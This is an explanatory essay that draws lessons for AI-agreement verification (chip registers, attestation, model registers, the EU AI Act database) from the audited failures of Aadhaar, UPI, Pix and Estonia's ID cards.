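# What failures of national digital ID and payment systems teach about verifiable AI oversight

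## Two kinds of verification system and why they can be compared

Verification by design means building a system so that outsiders can check a claim about it without trusting whoever makes the claim. Governments have run such systems at national scale for more than two decades. A bank in India can check a new customer's identity without taking her word for it. She puts a finger on a scanner, and a central database confirms the match. A shopkeeper in Brazil can see within seconds that a payment has arrived, without relying on what the customer's phone shows. Shared national systems for identity, payments and data exchange are usually called digital public infrastructure, because other services are built on them.

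Researchers and some governments now propose similar verification systems for artificial intelligence. These would check whether a data centre holds the chips its owner declared, whether a company trained a model as it reported, and whether somebody tested the model before release. Very few of them have run at scale. Identity and payment systems have already done so, producing trials, audits, court cases and years of operating statistics. These records can serve as evidence for AI oversight if the two kinds of system are similar enough.

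### What the AI proposals would check

Attestation is a statement about a device's identity and software, signed with a key stored in its hardware. An AI chip would sign this statement, and an inspector would check it against a list of genuine chips and approved software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, treats this as one of six "layers" that states could use to check each other's compliance with rules on AI. The on-chip layer would build on two existing features: secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which runs a workload in memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. Versions of both are already common because they protect ordinary customers against intruders. It is harder to go from showing that a chip started with approved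 system software to showing that a cluster trained a particular model on particular data, and Baker and colleagues list this step among the unsolved research problems.

Attestation also leaves a gap that only some kind of register can fill, because an inspector can't use signed statements from ten thousand chips to detect another ten thousand in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks, checking that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A chip register would record each high-end chip, its owner and its site. Some proposals add location verification, which checks where a chip is after its sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill that reached the US Senate in May 2025, called for it on exported chips. A model register would record who developed a model and which tests it passed.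 China already requires many providers of public generative AI services to file those services with its internet regulator, and the European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems.

Logging mandates require a developer or deployer to keep a record of what a system did, so that an investigator can reconstruct it. The AI Act contains one for high-risk systems. In the international proposals, the records would come from the chips or from devices attached to them, and inspectors could test whether the records are complete. Baker and colleagues describe one such test, in which inspectors add up the computing that a data centre's owner reports and compare the sum with a total estimated from power meters and similar sensors. If the reported sum is lower, some of the computing went unreported.

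On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies called for such tools in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. An early copy carries 1,171 names, and the count had passed 1,200 when Fortune (2026) covered it the next day. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They argue that competition puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone.

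A joint slowdown among rivals needs some way for each of them to see that the others have slowed. The tools above are the leading candidates, although the statement mentions no chips, registers or logs and does not endorse any particular mechanism. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues more broadly for replacing "institutional faith" with "verifiable evidence" where AI's outputs carry high stakes.

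None of these people can point to a finished product. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances considerably. The other three layers, which rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work either.

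### The national systems

Aadhaar is India's identity system, run by a government body called the Unique Identification Authority of India. The authority has issued twelve-digit numbers since 2010, and well over a billion people hold one. At enrolment, an agent records a person's name, address, date of birth and gender, photographs their face, and scans ten fingers and both irises. When a bank or welfare office needs to check that a person holds a given number, it sends the authority the number and a fresh scan or a one-time code from the holder's phone, and the authority replies yes or no. The authority's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said in a speech that it handles about 100 million such checks a day from more than 600 organisations, the news agency IANS reported in *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). The authority is preparing for 250 to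 300 million checks a day.

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts. A payer picks a recipient in a phone app and usually enters a PIN. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the central switch, then passes instructions to the two banks, which debit the payer's account and credit the recipient's. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports that UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026. That is about 824 million payments a day, or 9,500 a second, averaging about 1,260 rupees each. UPI accounted for 86.7% of all payment transactions in India in the first half of 2026, so a UPI failure would disrupt most of the country's payments.

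Brazil's counterpart is Pix, which the country's central bank launched in November 2020 and operates. Users register a phone number, e-mail address, tax number or random string as a "key", and the central bank keeps the directory that links each key to an account. Brazil's larger banks have to take part. Pix carried more than 60 billion payments in 2024, in a country of just over 210 million people. Brazil also has digital identity and data exchange systems, and Open Future's *Why Digital Public Infrastructures* (2026) describes these and Pix together as one of three major projects of this type in the world, alongside India's.

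Estonia has only about 1.4 million people, but its system is older and reaches further into the work of government. Since 2002 the state has issued identity cards with a chip that holds signing keys. Estonians use the cards to log in to public services and sign contracts. The system also includes X-Road, a data exchange layer in operation since 2001. X-Road has no central database, so each agency keeps its own records. When one agency needs data from another, it sends a signed and encrypted request, which both sides log. X-Road carries more than a billion requests a year. Of the national systems described here, Estonia's is technically the closest to the AI proposals, because a person proves identity with a key held in hardware, much as an AI chip would.

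### The chain they share

All of these systems, and the AI proposals, follow the same sequence: enrol, issue a credential, check at the point of use, act on the result, log, and review. The sequence is easiest to see by comparing a woman who collects subsidised grain at an Indian ration shop with a company that wants to begin a large training run under some future agreement on AI.

Enrolment is the first entry of a person, chip or model in a register. The woman enrolled years ago, at a desk with a scanner. The operator (the body that runs a verification system, not those it checks or those who audit it) then searched the register for any other entry belonging to her, a step called deduplication. The company's chips would go through something similar at the factory or at the point of sale. After this step, the woman receives a number as her credential, and the chip receives a signing key.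 Every later check depends on a root of trust, meaning a key or component that nobody can check in the same way. If somebody corrupts the Indian authority's database or steals the chip maker's master key, the checks will keep producing answers, but they will be worthless.

At the shop, the woman puts her finger on a reader. This is authentication, a check at the moment of use that a person or device is the one registered. A false rejection occurs when a legitimate person or device fails the check, and a false acceptance occurs when an illegitimate one passes. Operators can usually trade one error against the other by making the test stricter or looser, but they cannot eliminate both.

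Someone must then act on the result of the check. The shopkeeper hands over the grain or refuses, and the training run goes ahead or stops. If no result comes back because the network is down, what happens depends on whether the designers chose a fail-open setting, which allows the action, or a fail-closed one, which blocks it. They may also have provided an override, an authorised and recorded way to proceed when a check fails. Without an override, a failed check leads to exclusion, which means that a person or firm loses something they are entitled to because a check failed or nobody could make it. Baker and colleagues see danger at this stage for AI as well. They advise caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve an enforcement action. A ration shop with a "no match, no grain" rule has no such separation,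 because a failed scan is enough to deny someone grain.

People can also easily overrate what a successful check establishes. A matching fingerprint shows that the woman is the registered holder of her number, but it doesn't show whether her household qualifies for subsidised grain. Baker and colleagues make the same reservation about AI. An inspector might be able to prove that a company trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, or that the model scored below some threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, but cryptography cannot establish whether those limits keep anybody safe.

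The last two stages determine what anyone can learn afterwards. A tamper-evident log is a record built so that outsiders can detect later deletion or alteration. Auditability is the degree to which someone independent of the operator can establish what the system did. Even a perfect record provides no auditability if only the operator may read it. Records that people can read also create a risk of function creep, which is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those approved. Baker and colleagues warn that AI verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

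### Where the comparison weakens

The most obvious difference is scale. Aadhaar covers more than a billion people, while high-end AI chips number in the millions. Baker and colleagues would focus only on uses of thousands of chips over several months, which few companies and governments can afford. The contrast is visible within India, where the government's subsidised computing programme had a little over 38,000 AI processors on offer in August 2025.

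This changes which errors matter. At an illustrative false rejection rate of one in a thousand, 100 million checks a day would produce 100,000 false rejections, too many to investigate individually. Five million chips checked once a day would produce 5,000, spread over a few dozen companies with engineers who can investigate them. False acceptances matter more in AI oversight. A welfare scheme can survive one fake identity being used to claim grain or a pension, but one concealed cluster could be the violation that an AI agreement exists to prevent. An error rate that would be excellent in a national identity system may therefore be useless for AI oversight. The smaller scale also means that a manual procedure too clumsy for a billion people may be workable for fifty data centres.

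The parties under scrutiny also have different means and motives. Most people at a ration shop want to pass a check they are entitled to pass, and they have little money or time to contest a failure. An AI developer has lawyers, and a state has laboratories, intelligence agencies and possibly a strong reason to cheat. Baker and colleagues aim for verification that works even against states determined to hide a breach. They also count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of the on-chip layer. A state might well influence the factory that makes the chips, whereas Aadhaar holders have no control over the design of the fingerprint reader.

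Failures in national systems are therefore better evidence about AI oversight than successes are. If ordinary fraudsters with modest resources have beaten a mechanism in a national system, a state could presumably beat the same mechanism in an AI chip. But a mechanism's success against ordinary fraudsters is only weak evidence that it would withstand a state.

The two kinds of system also differ in what one can infer from an incomplete check. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a party which refuses to cooperate is hiding something, and suggest that AI agreements could adopt the same rule. It would be wrong and cruel to presume this of a labourer whose fingertips are too worn for the scanner to read. The presumption is more reasonable for a large company, though chips and networks also break down for innocent reasons.

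Models are also harder to identify than people or chips. A person's fingerprints and face change slowly, and a person cannot be duplicated. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and anyone with a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces) can alter or duplicate them without limit. A register could store a cryptographic digest of the weights, a short code that changes completely if a single number changes, but it would then treat every minor update as a different model. If it accepted near matches instead, someone would have to decide how much change makes a different model, and there is no agreed answer. A chip is one object with one serial number for its whole life, so lessons from identity registers fit chip registers much better than model registers.

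Finally, the national systems have an operator that everyone must accept. The Indian bank doesn't have to trust its customer, but it does trust the identity authority. Rival states have no such body, which is why Baker and colleagues devote so much effort to devices that both sides have vetted and small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. It is also why there are six layers, each meant to verify compliance independently, so that verification doesn't depend on any single operator or key.

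### India's own link between the two

India's government has itself linked digital ID and payment systems to AI governance. In July 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a committee to draft the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which was published on 5 November. *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommends a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into a system's architecture so that compliance follows automatically. The committee's slogan for this is "digital architecture enforces what law requires". For India, the committee writes, this means using infrastructure like UPI and Aadhaar to reach billions of users with privacy, accountability and auditability built in.

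The committee's worked example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a financial-sector scheme in which a digital token represents a person's permission to share data. The committee considers extending DEPA to the personal data used to train AI models, which would make the use of that data easier to trace and audit. It notes that privacy-preserving techniques can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that controls on training data do little once the model has been trained and released. The committee therefore also wants algorithm audits, transparency rules and sector-specific regulation. It adds that techno-legal measures tend to work best where somebody has already tested them.

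This is quite different from chips that attest to their workloads. The committee prefers to govern AI applications through existing sector regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology, and most of its proposals are voluntary. They overlap with verification mainly in consent records, labels that show where content came from, and audit trails, which the committee wants especially in critical sectors to guard against loss of control.

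On 23 January 2026, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper that went further. The Independent Directors Databank (2026), a service for Indian company directors, says the paper argues that command-and-control law cannot keep up with AI, and that Aadhaar, UPI, DEPA and the document store DigiLocker would let India spread compliance cheaply through auditable, consent-based systems. *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, by the law firm AMLEGALS, lists automated checks and audit trails among the paper's founding pillars. It also highlights the paper's distinction between AI "users" and AI "subjects", such as people whose welfare benefits depend on an automated decision, who need protections of their own. Aadhaar's history makes this distinction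 especially relevant. DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports the white paper's warning that India's AI governance is fragmented and reactive, and that deployment will probably keep outpacing the safeguards until the new mechanisms work at scale.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that the success of Aadhaar and UPI "was not accidental" and came from "a few replicable principles", according to Biometric Update's *Will India’s success with population-scale digital infrastructure translate to AI*.

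*From Digital Public Infrastructure to AI Governance* (Tharran, 2026) examines whether the principles replicate by comparing India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. These countries were chosen for their differences, so that any pattern they share is harder to put down to a common background. The study traces six mechanisms by which experience with digital infrastructure might make a state better at governing AI, and weighs three hypotheses: that the capacity transfers directly, that it does not transfer because AI is too different, and that it transfers only under certain conditions. The evidence favours the third. Capacity carries over only in part, and only where a country has independent regulators, enforceable data-protection law and accountability mechanisms. Tharran finds that infrastructure programmes do not create these on their own.

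The study covers only four countries, and Tharran calls for quantitative work to follow. It examines state capacity, which Tharran divides into seven parts, including enforcement, technical skill and control over computing power. It does not test whether any particular check on a chip or a model would work. It is still directly relevant to the Indian plan, because a government can copy the technology behind Aadhaar or UPI but lack the conditions for transferring it successfully.

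India's position on those conditions is mixed. Parliament adopted a data-protection law in August 2023, but the rules needed to bring it into force were still pending when the drafting committee wrote. A February 2026 government document on the Press Information Bureau's site describes the AI Governance Group, an expert committee and the AI Safety Institute as new institutions. The Governance Group's job is to coordinate ministries, and it is chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, whose office wrote the white paper. On 19 December 2025, the minister Jitin Prasada told the upper house of parliament that the Guidelines create no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies" (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). India will instead rely on existing laws and sector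 regulators.

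## Registers: duplicate, missing and wrong entries

A verification system can check only what somebody has entered in its register. If one woman holds two Aadhaar numbers, both will pass every fingerprint check, because the fingerprints are hers. If a chip has no entry, nobody will check it. Mistakes at enrolment therefore limit how reliable every later stage can be.

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) documents such mistakes in detail. It covers the authority's work from 2014 to 2019, with some figures updated to March 2021.

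### How Aadhaar looks for duplicates

If the scanner fails four times to get a good reading of an applicant, the enrolment agent may accept a poor one. The authority allows this "forced capture" so that agents don't have to turn people away. It then searches its database twice, first comparing the applicant's name and other personal details with existing records, then comparing the fingerprints and irises with those of everybody already enrolled. The authority uses matching software from three suppliers. When one supplier's software flags a duplicate, another supplier's rechecks it, and a human reviewer looks at the case before the authority rejects anyone. Applicants who pass these checks receive their number.

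Two scans of the same finger are never quite identical, so the software gives each comparison a similarity score and treats any score above a threshold as a match. In a false match, scans from two different people score above the threshold, and a legitimate applicant looks like a duplicate. In a missed match, someone enrols a second time, but their scans score below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but lets more real duplicates through.

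False matches increase faster than the register grows, because each new person is compared with everyone already enrolled. Enrolling N people takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or roughly N²/2. For 1.2 billion people, that is about 720 quadrillion comparisons (7.2 × 10¹⁷). If the software wrongly matched only one pair in a trillion, it would still produce about 720,000 false matches.

At the same error rate, a trial with a million people would produce half a false match on average, so usually one or none. The national register is 1,200 times as large as the trial but would have 1.44 million times as many errors. A trial that finds no false matches is therefore weak evidence about the full system. To keep the total number of errors constant as the register grows, the error rate would have to fall with the square of the register's size.

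A false-match rate of one in a trillion is possible only because the software combines comparisons of several body parts. If each finger had a false-match rate of one in ten thousand, and errors on different fingers were independent, the rate for three fingers would be one in a trillion. But the errors are not fully independent, because work that wears down one fingertip probably wears down the others too.

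The number of missed duplicates depends on how many people try to enrol twice and what share of them the software misses. The size of the register has little direct effect, but an operator who raises the threshold to limit false matches as the register grows will miss more of the people who try to enrol twice.

### What the Indian auditor found

By the end of March 2019 the authority had issued 1.11 billion numbers after the software search alone, and another 8.9 million to people whom the suppliers' software had rejected but manual checks then approved. This second group makes up about one in 125 of all biometric enrolments. If each person in it represents one false match, the software wrongly matched about 14 pairs in a trillion. This estimate is rough because bad scans may explain some of the rejections and the reviewers may have approved some real duplicates. Even so, a register that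 relied on software alone would have turned away millions of people, many of them entitled to a number.

A further 115 million numbers, more than 9% of the total, never went through the biometric search. Nearly all belong to children under five, whom the authority enrols with a photograph and a link to a parent's number. The authority told the auditor that duplicates among these children were rare, but later accepted that its check for them "may not be as robust" as the biometric one. Children have to supply fingerprints and iris scans after they turn five. By November 2019 the authority had deactivated about 4.1 million numbers because the children had not done so, and the auditor noted that some of those children might since have enrolled again.

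The authority had also cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, roughly one in every 2,600 issued. The auditor calculated that this averaged at least 145 a day over nine years. At one regional office, in Bengaluru, residents had reported 5,388 cases of multiple numbers in five years. The authority said it ran an automated "self-cleaning" process to find duplicates, yet residents reported 860 cases to that office in 2018–19. The auditor concluded that the process wasn't effective enough, but conceded that the reported cases were few compared with the total number of Aadhaar holders.

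The Bengaluru office had also received reports of the opposite error, in which different people had numbers linked to the same biometric data. This is probably worse for the people concerned, because whoever's fingerprints are on file can presumably pass as both, and the other person can't pass at all.

In reply, the authority put the accuracy of biometric deduplication at 99.9%, or slightly less for people with poor biometrics, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. If it means that the software catches 999 of every 1,000 attempts to enrol twice, the 475,000 cancelled numbers imply some 475 million attempts. That isn't credible unless most of the duplicates belonged to young children who had skipped the biometric search. If it means that 999 of every 1,000 numbers are unique, the figure is consistent with the 475,000 cancellations, but also with more than a million duplicates. Separate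 rates for false matches and missed matches, with a statement of what each is a share of, would be more informative, and the operator of an AI register should have to provide them.

The cancelled numbers are also only the duplicates that somebody found. The auditor could not estimate the rest because it did not get access to other regional offices' records, and headquarters had no regional breakdown. The authority did not supply the dates when it had issued and cancelled the duplicates, so outsiders could not work out how long each one had remained usable.

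The database also had errors unrelated to matching. The authority had improved the quality of its scans over time, but the auditor found that faulty records from earlier years remained. Until July 2016, enrolment agencies gave applicants' documents to a contractor for scanning, and some documents never reached the database. Nearly ten years after issuing its first number, the authority still could not tell the auditor how many numbers lacked supporting documents.

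The law also restricted Aadhaar to people who had lived in India for at least 182 of the previous 365 days, with an exception since 2019 for Indian passport holders living abroad. Applicants confirmed that they met the residence rule by ticking a box, and nobody checked whether this was true. The authority had built one of the world's largest biometric systems to establish that each applicant was unique, but even better matching software would not have shown whether they were eligible.

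### Keeping a chip register up to date

Manufacturers give each chip a serial number, so a simple lookup can find two entries for the same chip. Aadhaar's problem of having to make quadrillions of approximate comparisons to find duplicates therefore mostly doesn't apply to chips. Outdated entries and unregistered chips would be more likely problems for a chip register.

A useful entry would hold a chip's owner, site, serial number and type, the server it sits in, and the public key that matches the signing key inside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose starting with a known location for each chip. Inspectors could establish this by checking an owner's declaration on site, or by monitoring the factories that make the chips. After that, cameras or mechanisms on the chip would show whether it had moved. They prefer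 tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers can also increasingly spread one training run over many sites, whereas only a few companies make advanced chips.

After leaving the factory, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, explains Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Each transaction is an opportunity to divert the chip. A register would need an update each time, and the seller's report alone would not be enough, since a seller could name a shell company as the buyer. A safer rule would keep the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer had confirmed receipt and an inspector or a remote check had found it at its new site. Owners would also have to report broken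 and scrapped chips, because they could otherwise use a dead chip's entry to hide a working one.

Serial numbers are weak evidence. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites press reports that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment.

### How much a register of declared chips would miss

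The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. No official register of these chips exists, but export licences and sales records serve a similar purpose in theory. Estimates of smuggling therefore give some idea of how wrong such records can be about where the chips are.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The research group used two methods to reach this figure. The first added up allegations from indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted the total for false claims and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles,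 which gave about 700,000.

Known smuggling allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and most remain unproven in court. The rest of the estimate depends largely on what share of smuggling becomes publicly known. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an earlier estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. This is broadly compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were fully independent, because Epoch AI took parts of its market model from the CNAS work.

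If a register at the end of 2025 had listed every AI chip in the world except the smuggled ones, it would have missed about 3% of the world's AI computing power, on Epoch AI's median estimate. But the missing chips would have made up roughly a third of the AI computing power in China. For an agreement between rival states, the overall percentage matters much less than whether one party holds most of the missing chips.

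The missing amount is also large compared with what a violation might need. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly do a large training run, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. The smuggled total would be enough for more than a hundred such sites.

In one of Epoch AI's cases, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary company that was redirecting the servers to China. A register based on sales reports would have listed that company as the lawful owner. But prosecutors also say the company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying, which an inspector might have noticed by comparing each owner's chips with the space and power at its sites.

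The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. A register should reveal this kind of gap between imports and a physical count, which here was about 50,000 processors. The gap does not establish where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

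These figures do not predict how many chips would escape a future agreement. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so smugglers there currently have little to fear from their own government. If China joined an agreement, it could require owners to declare their chips, perhaps with an amnesty for how they got them. But a government that planned to cheat would find chips without a paper trail the easiest to hide. Inspectors would also need to know who uses the chips, not just who owns them. Epoch AI leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent through cloud services, which US rules generally permit. A register of owners and sites would list those chips correctly but would not identify the customers renting them.

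### Why models are harder to register

The simplest identifier for a model is the digest of its weights. Anyone with the file can recompute it, and a match shows that two files are identical. But a mismatch shows very little, because the digest changes if a developer alters a single weight or stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, which is routine before deployment. A developer can even reorder the units inside a layer and adjust the next layer to fit, which produces a different file that gives the same answers apart from rounding.

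Digests are therefore useful to an honest developer. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to be able to confirm that the code and weights in a safety evaluation are the same as those in training or deployment, and a digest can help with that. But digests are nearly useless against a dishonest developer, because they can't help anyone find a model that its owner has altered to hide it.

Nobody has settled which models made from other models, if any, should inherit the original's registration. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The result may keep almost all of the original's abilities but lose its safety training, so the original's test results may no longer apply. Developers can also merge two models into one that derives from both, for example by averaging their corresponding weights. In distillation, a developer trains a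 new model on the outputs of an older one. Much of the older model's ability may carry over even if the two have different designs and no weights in common.

A register could instead compare behaviour, by putting the same questions to every model and looking for similar answers. As with Aadhaar, the number of comparisons would turn even a low error rate into many false matches. A million models form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false matches. The real rate could well be higher, because many models share a parent or learned from the same public text. A developer could also train a model to answer the test questions differently, whereas few people can change the irises that Aadhaar scans.

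A more practical register would cover only the largest models and have developers declare how each one descends from others. The rules would define in advance which changes require a new entry, such as a certain amount of further training or a worse result on a safety test. With a few hundred entries, staff could examine doubtful cases by hand. But the register would depend on developers' declarations, and without independent checks it would have the same weakness as India's residence rule.

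### Registers of algorithms so far

Several governments keep registers of algorithms or AI services, which depend mainly on what organisations declare. The Netherlands opened its public Algorithm Register for government bodies in December 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used. They named 433, of which only about 5% were in the register. Registration was not yet legally required.

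Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records.

China's internet regulator published its first list of registered recommendation algorithms, with 30 entries, in August 2022, and by the end of 2024 it had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services. Companies have a strong reason to file, since they need the regulator's acceptance to offer many such services to the public. The generative AI rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory's most capable unreleased model could legally be missing from the register of generative AI services.

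Only the Dutch figure measures completeness, because the auditors had a separate count to compare the register with. That count also came from the organisations themselves, so the true share may have been even lower. Without knowing how many systems should be registered, nobody can tell whether 33 records or 302 filings are most of the total or a small part of it.

### The European Union's database

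The AI Act's database of high-risk systems will cover private companies as well as public bodies. According to *Article 49*, a page from the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers must register themselves and most high-risk systems before putting them on the market. These include systems for schools, recruitment and law enforcement. The provider or its representative enters the data, according to the Commission's *Article 71*, and most of the database will be open to the public.

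The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to enter the system's trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" that makes it traceable, its purpose, the data it uses, how it works, and whether it is still on the market. They must also upload a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. There is no field for a hash of the weights or the name of the underlying model, so a provider could replace the model inside a registered product and the public entry might look much the same.

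The database also has gaps in coverage. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database explain that safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead. Only certain authorities can see entries in some security-related areas. Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system, but private companies that use somebody else's system don't have to. New providers must prove their identity before registering anything, so the database will be better evidence of who made an entry than of whether the entry is true.

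Some AI systems fall within a high-risk area, but their providers judge that they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register these systems, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments refused, as the law firm Cooley recounts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, therefore still requires providers to register these systems but shortens the form.

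The amendment removed two fields that were in the original 2024 text, a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk and a list of the countries where it was available. Providers must still name the legal exemption they rely on and keep a written assessment that national authorities can request. The public will see which exemption a company has claimed but not its reasoning. This is still much better than dropping registration, because a wrong claim will leave an entry that somebody can question. If registration had been dropped, providers could have left themselves out of the register on their own judgement, and regulators would have had no list of those who had done so.

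On paper, companies already have a duty to register high-risk systems, but they have no working database to register in and no definition yet in force of what belongs there. The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, but not the duty to register, which is in a different part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that duty as formally applicable from 2 August 2026. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027.

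Older systems may never be registered. If a high-risk system was put on the market before the main rules take effect, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A chip register that began at the factory would leave a similar gap, because the millions of AI chips already in use would stay outside it until their owners declared or scrapped them.

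## Signing keys in identity cards and AI chips

A register entry shows that somebody declared a chip, but an inspector can't use it to tell whether the machine answering a remote check is that chip or another computer imitating it. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy than a serial number. Secure websites and Estonia's identity cards rely on such keys. The Dutch government in 2011 and the Estonian government in 2017 learned that they could no longer trust keys on which many of their services depended.

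### How attestation works

Signing keys come in pairs. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, and nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public key. During manufacture, the chip maker fixes a private key in the chip so that software can ask for signatures but can't read the key. The maker also certifies, in a short signed file called a certificate, that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular type.

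When the chip starts, a small piece of permanent code computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. A hash is the same kind of digest that a model register might store. That software then hashes the piece after it, and so on. The chip combines the results in a protected memory slot, using the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next piece of software)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads late can't erase the trace of what loaded before it. Engineers call the final value a measurement.

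To check the chip, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together and returns this signed response with its certificate. The verifier confirms that the signature matches the public key in the certificate, that the maker signed the certificate and hasn't revoked it, and that the random number is the one it just sent. Without the random number, an owner could record a good response, load different software and replay the recording. The verifier then checks the measurement against a list of approved software.

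Estonians go through a simpler version of this exchange when they log in to the tax office's website with an identity card. The website sends a random number, the card signs it after the holder enters a PIN, and the website checks the signature against the holder's certificate. The card doesn't report what software it is running.

### What a valid attestation proves

If the root of trust is sound, a valid attestation proves that a device holding a particular key loaded particular code, but not that the code is safe. Someone may have put the code on the approved list before anyone found its flaws. The chip also measures the software as it loads, so the measurement stays the same if an intruder later takes control of the running program.

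An attestation also cannot reveal undeclared chips, and it shows little about the purpose of a training run. The measured code is often only the system software, which runs any program the owner supplies. Even if the measurement covers the training program, a developer can use the same program to train a model on hospital records or on a collection of computer viruses. According to Baker and colleagues, the unsolved step is showing which model and data were involved.

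### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

The Estonian cards used RSA, a method in which a card picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N. Its security depends on nobody being able to split N back into p and q. Finding large primes is slow work for the tiny processor in a card, so the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, used a shortcut. Every prime had the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

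where M is the product of the first 126 primes and only k and a varied from key to key.

This made the primes far less random than they should have been. The figures come from Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by a technology company that worked on the repair. A 1,024-bit prime should contain roughly a thousand bits of randomness. But *M* takes up 961 of those bits, which leaves about 60 for *k*, and *a* has only about 2²⁵⁴ possible values. Each prime therefore contained little more than 300 random bits.

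That is still too many to try one by one. But a known algorithm can recover the primes from partial information about them, and the researchers who found the flaw used it to cut the search to about 2³⁴ (17 billion) values. Breaking one card would take a single processor about 140 years and use around $1,000 of electricity. The search divides easily between machines, so a thousand processors could finish it in about seven weeks.

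This is an expensive way to impersonate an average citizen, but it is cheap relative to the value of a minister's signature. It would also be cheap relative to the price of an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

The comparison with attestation is close because the same flaw affected hardware used for it. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports that the flaw affected a billion or more chips worldwide. They included trusted platform modules in machines from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. These modules store measurements and sign attestations on ordinary computers.

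#### Warning, suspension and renewal

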